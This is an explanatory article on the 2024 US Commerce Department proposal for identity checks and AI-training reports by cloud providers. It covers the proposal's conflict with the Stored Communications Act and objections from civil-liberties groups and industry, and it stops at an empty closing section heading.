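# Civil-liberties objections to identity checks on cloud computing customers

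## What would the 2024 proposal have required, and who objected?

On January 29, 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, keep records on them, and tell the government when a foreigner trains certain large AI models on rented machines. Rules that require companies to identify their customers are called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, and banks have long followed them. Civil-liberties groups objected that this one would give the government customer records without a subpoena or warrant and leave companies holding large amounts of identity data. The proposal was a draft for public comment and had no legal force.

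The proposal would have applied to companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means renting out computing, storage or networking on which customers run software they choose. A customer might rent a virtual private server, a slice of a physical machine that behaves like a separate computer, and use it to run a website or a database. The information providers ask for before opening an account varies, but most want an email address and a payment method.

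### Why the government wanted names

Hackers also rent these servers. When a Chinese or Russian group attacks an American company from a server in Virginia, the victim's logs show a domestic IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). US law also bars the National Security Agency from monitoring American networks, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, a news report from April 2024. Attackers tend to rent servers only briefly, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes how they set up, use and abandon accounts before anyone can investigate. It also describes a criminal market in stolen logins to accounts their owners no longer use.

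Resellers make cloud customers harder to trace because they buy capacity from a provider and sell it on, so the provider may know nothing about the user. In the text of the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), Commerce complained that foreign resellers might not track identity at all, which often left investigators without names even when they used compulsory legal process. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the department cited other industries where know-your-customer (KYC) rules already help firms spot fraud, theft and terrorist financing.

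### Three years from order to proposal

The idea dates from January 19, 2021, the last full day of the first Trump administration, when the White House issued Executive Order 13984. The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, in this case the one over hacking that President Obama declared in 2015. The order also listed the records that providers should keep, including a national identification number.

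The U.S. Department of Commerce missed the deadline. In September 2021 it published an advance notice, which agencies use to ask questions before drafting a rule. In that notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), the department asked whether providers could check foreigners without, in practice, checking everybody. Privacy advocates later worried about the same problem.

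Commerce received 21 comments. According to its summary, commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, though some thought skilled hackers would evade any check. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, wanted the government to consider identity checks on business customers well beyond IaaS. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, disagreed. Its *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021) singled out the identity section of the order as particularly problematic.

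Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of October 30, 2023, added two requirements. Providers would have to report when foreigners used their services to train certain AI models, and ensure that their foreign resellers also checked identities. Commerce covered both orders in a single proposal in January 2024 and took comments until April 29.

### One sign-up, step by step

If a web designer in Lisbon applied to rent a server from an American provider, the provider would handle the application under its Customer Identification Program (CIP), its written procedures for collecting, verifying and keeping customers' identity data. Each provider would write its own CIP to suit its size, products and risks, but the program would have to meet minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department.

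The provider would first have to determine whether the designer is a U.S. person. That term covers US citizens and lawful permanent residents wherever they live, organizations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States. A Portuguese student in Boston therefore counts as a U.S. person, but the designer, a Portuguese citizen in Lisbon, does not. Americans would have to answer the question too, and the provider would have to perform "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a U.S. person.

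If the designer is foreign, the provider would need, before opening the account:

- a full legal name;
- a home or business street address, and the places from which the designer will use the server;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, account number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and a telephone number;
- the IP addresses from which the designer logs in or administers the account, with the date and time of each occasion.

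The last item would grow for as long as the account stayed open. Commerce left out the national identification number listed in the 2021 order because it judged the number unnecessary and burdensome to verify.

It is unclear how much of this data Americans would have had to provide, because the proposal's preamble and draft regulation conflict. In the preamble, Commerce wrote that providers would collect the basic data from all prospective customers. Section 7.302 of the draft regulation would have required the listed data only for foreign customers and foreign owners, and let each provider decide what it needed from everyone else to determine whether they were foreign. Only the regulation would have had legal force, so the narrower reading is the better one. But a provider that needed the data to tell foreign customers from others would probably have asked everyone for it.

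If the designer had applied as a company, the same questions and checks would also have applied to its beneficial owners, meaning each individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the company or exercises substantial control over it. For example, three equal partners would all have had to identify themselves.

Commerce's proposal would have let providers verify a customer's identity through documents, other means, or both, as long as they reached a reasonable belief that they knew who the customer was. If a provider found that an applicant was a U.S. person with no foreign owners, the rest of the rule would not have applied to that applicant. The draft did not require providers to delete what these applicants had submitted as proof, but Commerce asked for comments on whether to add that requirement.

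If a customer failed the identity check, the CIP would have to specify when the provider would refuse to open an account, when it would allow restricted or monitored use while it kept trying to verify them, and when it would close the account. The preamble also calls for some form of redress for honest customers who fail the check.

The provider would then keep the designer's file, including a copy or description of any document it had relied on, for at least two years after the account closed or the designer last used it. A login record from the first day of a five-year account would therefore be seven years old before the provider could delete it. Commerce thought law enforcement needed the two years to obtain the information once an account came under suspicion.

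The provider would have to keep the file, protect it by encryption or similar means, and block access by employees with no need to see it. Commerce would instead receive a yearly certification describing the provider's methods, its number of customers, and some details about accounts whose foreign holders it had failed to verify.

### Scope, exemption and penalties

The definition of IaaS covers any product, including free trials, that supplies basing computing resources on which the customer can run software that is "not predefined." It includes virtual private servers and whole machines rented to one customer. In the preamble, Commerce also included content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website close to its readers; proxy services, which pass a user's traffic through another machine; and domain name resolution, which turns a web address into the numeric address of the machine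 behind it. Domain name registration is not covered.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for hosting companies, data centers and domain registrars, replied that the preamble contradicts the definition, because customers of a content delivery network or a resolution service cannot install software on it. The wording supports this objection, since the definition requires both the resources and the freedom to run one's own programs. The coalition also feared that "proxy services" might include virtual private networks, which many people use to keep their browsing private.

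Commerce estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The low figure covers a core group of American providers. The high figure adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in a 2020 census count, though Commerce acknowledged that most of them probably don't resell IaaS. It estimated the total cost to all firms at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year and gave no figure for the benefits.

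A provider would be exempt from the CIP requirements if Commerce approved its abuse deterrence program, a set of security practices. The provider would watch for warning signs, such as suspicious identity papers or odd account activity, and respond by, for instance, contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying the police. Commerce would consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before deciding, and could withdraw an exemption at any time. It would look favorably on providers that voluntarily helped law enforcement with forensic information and belonged to a consortium that shares data by privacy-preserving methods. Customers of an exempt provider might therefore give less information at sign-up but be monitored more closely afterward.

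The draft would also have let Commerce bar or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for foreigners in a whole country, if it found enough abuse of American servers. Each measure would have lapsed after 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

Violators would face the penalties set by IEEPA. The maximum civil fine is $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

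Proposed section 7.308 would have required providers to report to Commerce within 15 days of learning of a deal that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with potential uses in hacking. The report would have given the customer's name, contact details, payment data and login records, and described the training run and the security around the finished model. This requirement was separate from the CIP, and providers with abuse deterrence programs would not have been exempt from it.

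### The objectors

Commerce received 522 submissions on the proposal, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Supporters included Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, who told The Record that so much now runs in the cloud that the country has to protect it better. That is a reason to act, but it is little evidence about whether identity checks would work.

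Trade associations objected mainly to the cost and scope of the checks. NetChoice (2024), which represents Amazon and Google, called them overly burdensome and poorly targeted, and warned that they would favor foreign competitors. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition compared Commerce's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per customer with a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each KYC review. Bank reviews usually cover more, such as the source of a client's money, so the true gap is probably smaller.

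Eleven associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), also argued in a joint letter of April 29, 2024, that hackers would just supply false details (CCIA, 2024). They cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which had concluded in September 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse. In its own comment, CCIA (2024) disputed Commerce's authority to make companies collect data on dealings purely among Americans.

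The joint letter does raise privacy, but mostly as a business risk, since customers abroad might leave American providers if they suspected them of gathering data for the police. *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank outside both camps, likewise describes abuse deterrence programs as more promising than identity checks.

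Three other objectors put the rights of users first.

- April 29, 2024: The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), or CDT, a non-profit that works on digital rights, filed a six-page comment. It supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers, but argued that the AI-training reports would force providers to break the Stored Communications Act (SCA), the 1986 law that limits when they may give customer data to the government. It also asked Commerce to require less data, for less time.
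- April 30, 2024: The Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance that includes both technology companies and human-rights groups, posted a summary of its comment. In the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) it warned that stores of customer data would attract government orders and hackers alike, raised the same conflict with the SCA, and feared harm to civil society organizations around the world.
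- April 30, 2024: The Consumer Choice Center, a consumer advocacy group, dated its letter a day after the deadline. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) makes the case that every American customer would end up giving the same information as foreigners, and that police can already get what they need with a warrant.

The argument about warrants does not address Commerce's complaint, because a warrant can only obtain records that someone has kept. The Consumer Choice Center also objected that providers would have to notify law enforcement without a court order. For a provider's own customers, the draft lists notification only as one possible response within an optional abuse deterrence program. A provider would, however, have to report suspected abuse that a foreign reseller fails to prevent.

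Web searches turn up no comments on the 2024 proposal from some of the best-known American digital-rights organizations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Access Now. One of them may have filed a comment that appears only in the government's docket. In the most closely related EFF document, a letter from February 2026, EFF (2026) asks technology companies not to give user data to immigration authorities in response to a subpoena unless a court has confirmed that the subpoena is lawful. The letter takes no position on the Commerce proposal.

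## Would the AI-training reports have given the government customer records without legal process?

Under section 7.308 of the 2024 proposal, the AI-training reports would have given Commerce named customers' records without a subpoena, court order or warrant, even if nobody suspected the customers of anything. Critics argued that the Stored Communications Act (SCA) forbids this. Their argument is strong, but Commerce has a better reply than they acknowledged, based on the emergency-powers law behind the proposal.

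### What a provider would have reported

The reporting duty covered any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that wrote the proposal, gave examples that go beyond ordinary rentals. In one, an American company invests in a foreign company, pays partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will spend them on training. In another, an American company is training a model for a foreign client and must report once it learns that the model will be more capable than planned.

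The 15-day deadline would have run from the transaction, or from the provider's "knowledge" of it. The draft's definition of knowledge, borrowed from export controls, includes reason to know and awareness of a high probability. Commerce could infer that awareness if a provider deliberately avoided the facts, so not asking customers what they were doing would have been a poor defense.

Besides the customer's identity, payment and login data, the report would have included:

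- the estimated number of computing operations in the training run;
- its expected start and end dates;
- training practices, including the model of AI chip;
- how the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are protected, and any security breach in the past four years that exposed weights or source code.

Commerce could then have asked for more information about anything that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have had another 15 days to answer. Foreign resellers would have reported to their American provider, which would have passed the reports on to Commerce.

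Providers replied that they don't have much of this information. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wrote that its members cannot monitor what customers run, and asked Commerce to let them rely on customers' own statements. This argument is only partly convincing, because a provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, which limits how large a training run could be. But the provider may not know whether the customer is training a model or simulating the weather. Commerce did expect some monitoring, since the yearly certification would have had to describe the tools each provider uses to detect training runs.

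### What the SCA protects

Under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect information that people have given to a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) explains that Congress passed the SCA to add protection where the Constitution might provide none. The objection to section 7.308 is therefore based mainly on the SCA.

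The SCA applies to electronic communication services, such as email providers, and remote computing services, which sell storage or processing to the public. Neither may knowingly give "a record or other information pertaining to" a customer to a governmental entity unless an exception applies. *18 USC 2711*, reproduced by OpenJurist, defines "governmental entity" to include every federal department. The ban applies equally to American and foreign customers, but it does not stop providers from giving the same records to private companies.

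The government can still compel disclosure. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets out what it needs for each type of record:

| Legal process | What it requires | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A grand jury, a trial, or a statute that lets an agency issue one | Name, address, session times, network address, length and type of service, means of payment |
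| Court order | Specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | Other customer records |
| Warrant | Probable cause, found by a judge | All of these records, and the contents of stored communications |

The government wouldn't need a warrant for most of this data. It could get a customer's name, address and card number with a subpoena, usually without a judge's prior approval. Calling the reports "warrantless" is therefore accurate but misleading. CDT made the more careful claim that the proposal would have given the government the data without any legal process.

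CDT added that the government might need a court order for the login records, but this is debatable because the subpoena list includes session times and temporarily assigned network addresses. The government would probably need a court order for details of the training run, such as chip models and security breaches, because they are not on that list. It could not get one without a criminal investigation, and training a language model is not a crime it could investigate.

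### The argument that the reports were illegal

The fullest early statement came from two lawyers with long experience of government surveillance. Richard Salgado had been a computer-crime prosecutor and then ran Google's law enforcement and information security work, and Robert Litt had been the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, published their argument on April 23, six days before comments closed. CDT filed a similar one and cited them. With CDT's discussion of the exceptions added, it runs as follows:

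1. Most IaaS providers are also remote computing services under the SCA.
2. The SCA bars those services from giving customer records to the government without legal process, unless an exception applies.
3. No exception covers routine reports about AI training.
4. IEEPA, a general law from 1977, does not override the SCA, a specific law from 1986. An executive order or regulation cannot override it either.

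If all four are right, a provider that filed a report would break the SCA, and one that refused would face penalties under IEEPA.

The Global Network Initiative complained that the proposal did not explain how the reports could comply with the SCA. Several industry groups also raised the issue. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, called the proposal inconsistent with the law. BSA, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, asked Commerce to revise the reports to avoid violating it, while CCIA's joint letter asked only for clarification. The companies these groups represent had a commercial reason to oppose the reports, but they would also have borne the legal risk.

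### Are cloud providers covered by the SCA?

The two definitions overlap heavily. The SCA's wording comes from the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*.

| | Remote computing service (SCA) | IaaS product (2024 proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| What the business supplies | "computer storage or processing services" | "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" |
| Who receives it | The public | A consumer |
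| How it reaches them | An electronic communications system | Not specified |
| What the customer can do | Not specified | Run software of their own choice |

A company that rents servers to anyone with a credit card fits both. The Congressional Research Service uses cloud computing providers as its example of a remote computing service.

The words "to the public" exclude some businesses from the SCA. A company that runs computers only for its own subsidiaries would probably be excluded, and so might a contractor that builds one model for one foreign client, as in some of Commerce's examples. Reports from foreign resellers are harder to classify, because the American provider would be passing on records about someone else's customers. CDT allowed for such gaps by writing that IaaS providers will "usually" be covered. The gaps are too small to resolve section 7.308's overall conflict with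 the SCA, since the large public clouds are the obvious places to rent enough chips for a big training run.

### Could an exception apply?

The full list of exceptions, which FindLaw reproduces, includes one for emergencies. A provider may give records to the government if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay." The declared national emergency over hacking is not this kind of emergency. A provider could use the exception if it saw a customer preparing to shut down a hospital's computers, but could hardly use it for every large training run, particularly when it has 15 days to file a report.

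The SCA's consent exception is more promising. It lets a provider disclose records with the customer's "lawful consent," and Commerce could have told providers to obtain that consent before renting out large numbers of AI chips. CDT wrote that the exception doesn't apply, which is true of the proposal as drafted. The preamble mentions notifying customers about disclosure of their data, but that isn't the same as getting their consent. If Commerce had added a consent requirement, a court would have had to decide whether consent is lawful when the government makes it a condition of service.

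Congress has also written exceptions for particular problems. Providers may send reports of child sexual exploitation to a national clearinghouse, and investigators of telemarketing fraud can get a customer's name and address with a formal written request. Congress has written no similar exception for AI training or for emergencies declared under IEEPA. This supports the critics because it suggests that Congress writes an explicit exception when it wants reports without ordinary legal process.

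### Does the emergency-powers law override the SCA?

This is the weakest part of the critics' case, though it probably still succeeds. Salgado and Litt rely on a standard rule for reading statutes: a specific, later law usually prevails over a general, earlier one. But IEEPA's text, as published by GovInfo, specifically lets the president require any person to provide complete information about a covered transaction "in the form of reports or otherwise." Commerce could argue that IEEPA is therefore the more specific law on reporting foreign transactions, and that the SCA governs only ordinary investigations.

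The SCA's wording makes it difficult to argue that IEEPA overrides it. The SCA allows a governmental entity to demand customer records "only when" it uses one of the listed methods, with no exception for national security regulation. Courts also try to give effect to both laws where they can. Letting the SCA prevail here would do that, because IEEPA's reporting power would still apply to banks, exporters and every other business that the SCA doesn't cover. Letting IEEPA prevail would remove the SCA's limits whenever a president declared a relevant emergency.

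Commerce did not make this argument in the proposal, which never mentions the SCA. It came closest when replying to earlier comments about European and Californian privacy law, where it said it had tried to respect national and international obligations, either because the data was not protected or because an exemption applied. It did not say which exemption might cover the AI-training reports. Another part of the draft requires voluntary cooperation with law enforcement to be "consistent with otherwise applicable law," but Section 7.308 has no such wording.

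A practical defense of the reports is that subpoenas are a poor substitute, because an agency has to know whom to ask about, and the reports were meant to reveal training runs the government had not heard of. That explains why Commerce wanted the reports, but it is an argument for asking Congress to change the SCA.

### Which models would have counted?

CDT also complained that the reports might cover almost any large model. The draft applied to models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity," and its list of such activity included finding software flaws, tricking people into revealing information, and spreading disinformation. Models that write code can help find software flaws, and CDT pointed out that a model that produces only text or images could help with the other two.

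The draft's narrower test covered models that met the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model," a term for models that pose serious risks such as helping to make weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks. A model could also qualify if it "otherwise has technical parameters of concern," a phrase Commerce left undefined. Commerce planned to publish the thresholds later, possibly including an amount of computing power.

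Suppose a university group in São Paulo rents 64 AI chips from an American provider for 30 days to train a Portuguese language model. The university is a foreign person, and the model could write convincing scam emails, which is the kind of capability the definition describes. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, the run takes about 6.6 × 10²² operations.

The threshold then determines whether the provider must report the group. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to apply until Commerce chose its own. The São Paulo run is about 1,500 times smaller, so the provider would have nothing to report. With a threshold of 10²², it would have to send Commerce the university's payment details, the researchers' login records and a description of their work.

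CDT was therefore right that the wording excluded very little, but a high threshold could have excluded nearly everyone. Commerce intended to set and revise the thresholds through "interpretive rules," which agencies can normally issue without public comment. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that the thresholds would create legal duties and so required a comment period. Commerce's ability to revise the thresholds matters more to the São Paulo group than the general definition does, because a later notice could bring the group's work within the rule.

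Some supporters of identity checks also had doubts about the reports. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advised Commerce to go ahead with the checks but delay the AI provisions until allies adopted similar rules, warning that developers might otherwise move to foreign providers. They agreed that the definition would cover many language models, and thought a computing threshold was imperfect but probably the best option. A low threshold would flag more models than officials could review, while a high one would miss smaller dangerous models and developers who split their training among several providers.

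They also questioned why Commerce wanted to monitor training at all, since criminals had already used Llama 2, a model that anyone could download. Their comment does not discuss the SCA. Delay would have postponed the legal conflict without resolving it. CCIA's suggestion to limit the reports to countries of concern would not have resolved it either, because the SCA also covers customers from those countries.

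According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department interprets the SCA as allowing providers to share combined, anonymous data that reveals nothing about a particular customer. Providers might therefore have reported only how many large training runs they hosted each year. But Executive Order 14110 required the customer's identity, so Commerce could not have accepted totals alone while the order stood.

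CDT asked Commerce to drop the compelled disclosures in section 7.308, limit them to companies the SCA does not cover, or explain in detail how they complied with the law. Limiting them would have removed the conflict but exempted most of the providers Commerce wanted reports from.

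## What would identity checks mean for anonymous users, journalists and researchers?

The 2024 proposal would have made it much harder to rent an American server without giving the provider a real name. Objectors warned that this would endanger journalists, dissidents and civil society groups. They gave plausible reasons but almost no documented cases, and no evidence of harm to security researchers. Their stronger argument is that the checks were disproportionate, because honest customers would have had to identify themselves while capable hackers could have passed by using other people's identities.

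Objectors can't rely on the Stored Communications Act (SCA) here, because the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) conceded that collecting and keeping records, unlike reporting them, raises no problem under it. Officials would still have needed legal process to see an ordinary customer's file. But Commerce wanted providers to build these files partly to make law enforcement requests for them easier, which was one of the draft's stated purposes.

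### Why Americans might have had to show a passport

A provider can't identify its foreign customers without checking everyone. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* point out that a foreign hacker could avoid the checks by claiming to be American if the provider didn't verify it.

CDT found only three documents that a provider might demand as proof that a customer is a citizen or permanent resident: a US passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate. It chose them from the documents that American employers accept as proof of the right to work. A driver's license isn't enough, because foreign visitors can get one. CDT also expected many providers to keep copies of customers' documents, so that they could show an auditor they had done the check.

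The draft also counted anyone located in the United States as a U.S. person, which weakens the point about licenses. A Massachusetts license is fairly good evidence that a customer of any nationality lives in Massachusetts, though someone who has moved abroad may still have one. Americans living abroad would have had the most trouble, because they couldn't rely on their location and would probably have needed a passport.

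Under the draft regulation, an account would have been exempt from the rest of the rule only if the provider verified the customer's claim to be a U.S. person, using the same procedures it used for foreigners. This undercuts the assurance in the preamble, where Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that providers would not have to verify the identity of U.S. persons.

Commerce decided not to require national identification numbers, but that decision would also have been less reassuring if providers kept copies of passports, which show the holder's photograph and date of birth.

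The draft would have accepted a written description of a foreign customer's document instead of a copy. But unless Commerce added the deletion rule it had asked for comments on, a company facing large fines would probably have kept its evidence about Americans. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition added that providers' sign-up systems can't check identity documents or compare them with live images, so providers would have to hire outside firms to do it. Those firms might also hold copies.

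The coalition proposed letting providers treat a customer as American based on a US IP address, a US billing address or the customer's own statement. It also wanted to exempt cheap, mass-market services. These changes would have spared nearly every American from showing identity documents, but a hacker could have avoided the check by falsely claiming to be American.

### A dissident's server

CDT said stored identity documents would be especially risky for American journalists, dissidents and business people who often travel abroad. It thought foreigners faced a greater privacy risk because of the two-year retention rule. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) worried about civil society organizations and marginalized people around the world. Neither CDT's comment nor GNI's summary describes an actual case.

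At least one expert told NSTAC, the presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, that people under authoritarian governments might avoid American servers for fear that their own security services would learn who they were. The committee included this warning in its report *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made a similar point about people who depend on virtual private networks (VPNs) and other proxies.

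Suppose an activist in Hanoi rents a virtual private server from an American company and runs a proxy on it so that friends can read websites their government blocks. The provider would collect the same details as it would from any other customer, including a legal name, a street address and login records. If the activist gave a false name and failed the check, the provider could refuse the account, and the activist would probably have to reveal their real name to challenge the refusal.

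The friends would be better protected because they are not the provider's customers. The draft's requirement to log IP addresses applied to managing the account, which probably excludes traffic through the proxy. Any friend who bought an American proxy service would need to pass a check, unless the coalition was right that such services fall outside the definition of IaaS.

The Vietnamese government could ask the American provider for the activist's file. The SCA wouldn't prevent the provider from handing it over, because its ban on giving records to governments covers only American federal, state and local agencies. The draft restricted sharing with third parties but allowed any otherwise lawful access. The provider could still refuse, and would have good reason to.

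Renting the same server through a Vietnamese reseller would put the activist in more danger. The draft required foreign resellers to run the same identity checks and keep the same records, so the activist's file would be held by a company that the local police can search. A search could lead to the harm GNI feared more directly than a demand sent to a company in Virginia.

An organization in the United States could reduce the danger by renting the server and running the proxy itself. The provider would then check the organization and the people who control it, so the activist's name would not need to appear in the account records.

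### Other harms the objectors alleged

CDT, GNI and the Consumer Choice Center warned that hackers would target the stored data. ITIF was particularly concerned about scans of paper identity documents. NSTAC also reported a risk that the market in stolen identities would grow if hackers needed verified accounts. The draft required encryption or similar protection, which lowers the risk without removing it. None of these groups estimated how many more people would lose their data.

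CDT also saw a conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which often requires companies to delete personal data they are not using. The GDPR lets companies process data to meet a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law. An American provider would have needed another justification for keeping a Portuguese customer's login records, and European regulators might have rejected it. Fines under the GDPR can reach four percent of a company's annual revenue. As with the AI-training reports, Commerce did not say which exemption might apply.

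The Consumer Choice Center's letter had free speech in its heading, but its arguments were about privacy, data breaches and police powers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition came closer to a legal argument about speech. The emergency-powers law behind the proposal (IEEPA) doesn't let the president regulate the flow of information across borders, even indirectly, and the coalition argued that expensive checks on foreign customers would do that. A court might have disagreed, because the draft regulated who could open an account and didn't limit what they published. A blogger could still have written under a false name, but the host would have known the real one, so the danger to the blogger would have depended on who could get the host's records.

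Security researchers rent servers too, for example to scan the internet for vulnerable machines or to run decoys that attract hackers. Some may prefer not to do this under their own names. But CDT's comment, GNI's summary and the Consumer Choice Center's letter don't mention them, and no group appears to have documented harm to researchers from identity checks. The draft's definition of malicious activity also excluded activity that US law permits.

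### The case for knowing customers

Commerce believed many providers already collected the data on its list, but it gave no figure, and its summary of earlier comments mentions only email addresses and payment methods as normal requirements. According to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*, cloud companies did not gather customers' information at sign-up, largely because doing so was expensive and difficult. Commerce's point does apply to customers who pay by credit card, since the card is already linked to a name. Identity checks would have most affected people who pay in cryptocurrency and use a throwaway email address, a group that includes both dissidents and criminals.

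A senior Biden administration official told The Record that responsible companies in most industries know who their customers are, particularly when those customers could abuse their services. The International Center for Law & Economics argued in its 2021 *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* that cloud companies might not bother to identify their customers, because providers earn money from anonymous accounts while the victims of hacking bear much of the cost. The center acknowledged that American constitutional law has long protected anonymous speech, but described anonymity as one value to weigh against others, including law enforcement and national security.

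Before Commerce published its draft, the center wanted providers to collect minimal data at first and confirm customers' identities again later. A dated record of every login for as long as an account stays open is hard to describe as minimal, so the center's argument supports identity checks in general more strongly than the draft's version.

Copyright holders, like hacking investigators, have wanted better records. They have called for stricter identity rules for business customers, according to TorrentFreak's *Research Center*. They want to find the people who run pirate sites, and providers' files would help if they could get lawful access.

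Feldgoise and Dohmen, the Georgetown analysts who wanted Commerce to delay the AI-training reports, called customer identification an important step "despite its limitations." They thought it would help providers spot potentially malicious customers. But they said American checks alone would not stop hackers from using foreign providers, and urged Commerce to persuade allies to adopt matching rules.

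### Would the checks have worked?

ITIF expected hackers to lie about who they were, for example by using stolen cards or identities, hiding behind shell companies, or buying accounts that someone else had already verified. Its example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used valid accounts to get into the networks of American critical infrastructure and stayed in some of them for at least five years. This shows how patient and careful such groups are, but it is weaker evidence about cloud sign-ups, because logging in to a victim's network with a valid account is different from renting a server.

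Several experts also told NSTAC that they doubted identity checks would be useful, because the state-backed hackers who worry investigators most are also the best at appearing to be American, and they can break into someone else's server instead of renting one. One government official told the committee that they had no data on whether the checks would be useful.

The committee had its own interests, since Amazon's security chief co-wrote its report and its members included representatives of Microsoft and other technology companies that would have had to pay for the checks. Its finding was also about the 2021 order, which called for national identification numbers. The 2024 version required less, so it would have been cheaper and less intrusive but probably no better at catching impostors. Some government officials told the committee that identity checks would make the cloud more transparent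 and threats easier to monitor.

The checks could have had some value even against people who lied about their identity. Less skilled criminals might have given up or made mistakes. For example, a hacker who reused a phone number or cryptocurrency wallet under several false names would have given investigators a way to connect the accounts. Nobody has measured how often this would happen.

Some hackers would probably have moved to uncooperative hosts abroad. NSTAC treated this mainly as a drawback, because American companies could no longer help stop them. But it noted that while an FBI agent with a subpoena would lose access to the records, an intelligence agency allowed to monitor foreign networks might find the hackers easier to watch. The move would therefore have been a partial success for a government that wanted attackers off domestic servers.

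Even so, this is a weak reason to keep files on every foreign customer, because the most dangerous hackers were the most likely to give false information. People like the activist in Hanoi were the most likely to give their real details or avoid the service.

### Watching accounts instead of checking names

The Institute for Security and Technology thought identity checks would be only an inconvenience to sophisticated state hackers, who could recruit Americans to sign up on their behalf or invent American customers with US IP addresses. It warned that passing a check could create a false sense of security. It preferred abuse deterrence programs, a form of monitoring that could earn a provider an exemption from the checks.

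The institute asked Commerce to make these programs the default. Providers would need a list of minimum elements, time to set up a program before the identity rules applied to them, and a chance to fix problems before Commerce withdrew its approval. Otherwise, the institute argued, some providers that doubted they would win approval might set up identity checks instead.

The institute developed the idea in a later report, Kelly and Saade's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*. They recommended managing risk throughout an account's life, because a hacker who looks ordinary at sign-up may behave suspiciously later. Providers would work together in a consortium and could use federated learning, in which each company trains a shared detection model on its own data without sending that data to the others. Kelly and Saade advised against making government agencies standing members of the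 consortium.

This approach would suit a customer who is willing to be monitored but not named. It might not suit the activist, because monitoring software could flag a proxy. Proxies hide where traffic comes from, and many hackers want servers for the same purpose. NSTAC warned that providers can mistake legitimate activity for abuse and seriously harm innocent customers by cutting them off. The same could happen to a security researcher running scans.

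The Consumer Choice Center also objected that the draft favored exemptions for providers that voluntarily gave law enforcement forensic information. The center thought this would encourage companies to hand over more about their customers than the law allows. The Stored Communications Act would still have applied, but a company seeking an exemption would have had a reason to share everything the law permitted. Commerce could have reduced that pressure by dropping cooperation from its exemption criteria.

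### CDT's proposed repairs

For Americans, CDT wanted the rule to name the documents and other evidence that would prove U.S. person status, and to require providers to destroy documentary evidence promptly after verifying it. Naming the documents would have stopped providers from demanding more than they needed. If the list had included state driver's licenses, most Americans could have proved their status without a passport. CDT did not ask Commerce to abandon identity checks.

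Destroying the identity documents need not have prevented audits. A provider could have recorded which kind of document it saw, when it saw it, and how it checked it, much as the draft already allowed for foreign customers. Keeping only that record would have given auditors less to examine, but it would also have reduced the amount of personal data that could be stolen.

CDT asked Commerce to require less data about foreigners and a shorter retention period, but did not propose a specific list of data or number of months. Commerce had asked whether there were alternatives to keeping records for two years. Login records would have been a sensible place to start cutting, because they reveal a customer's movements and habits. But investigators would have lost some of their best leads, since a login address can expose a hacker who signed up under a false name. Even with all of CDT's changes,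 the activist in Hanoi would still have had to identify themselves to rent the server directly.

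## Has the proposal led to wider monitoring of computing?

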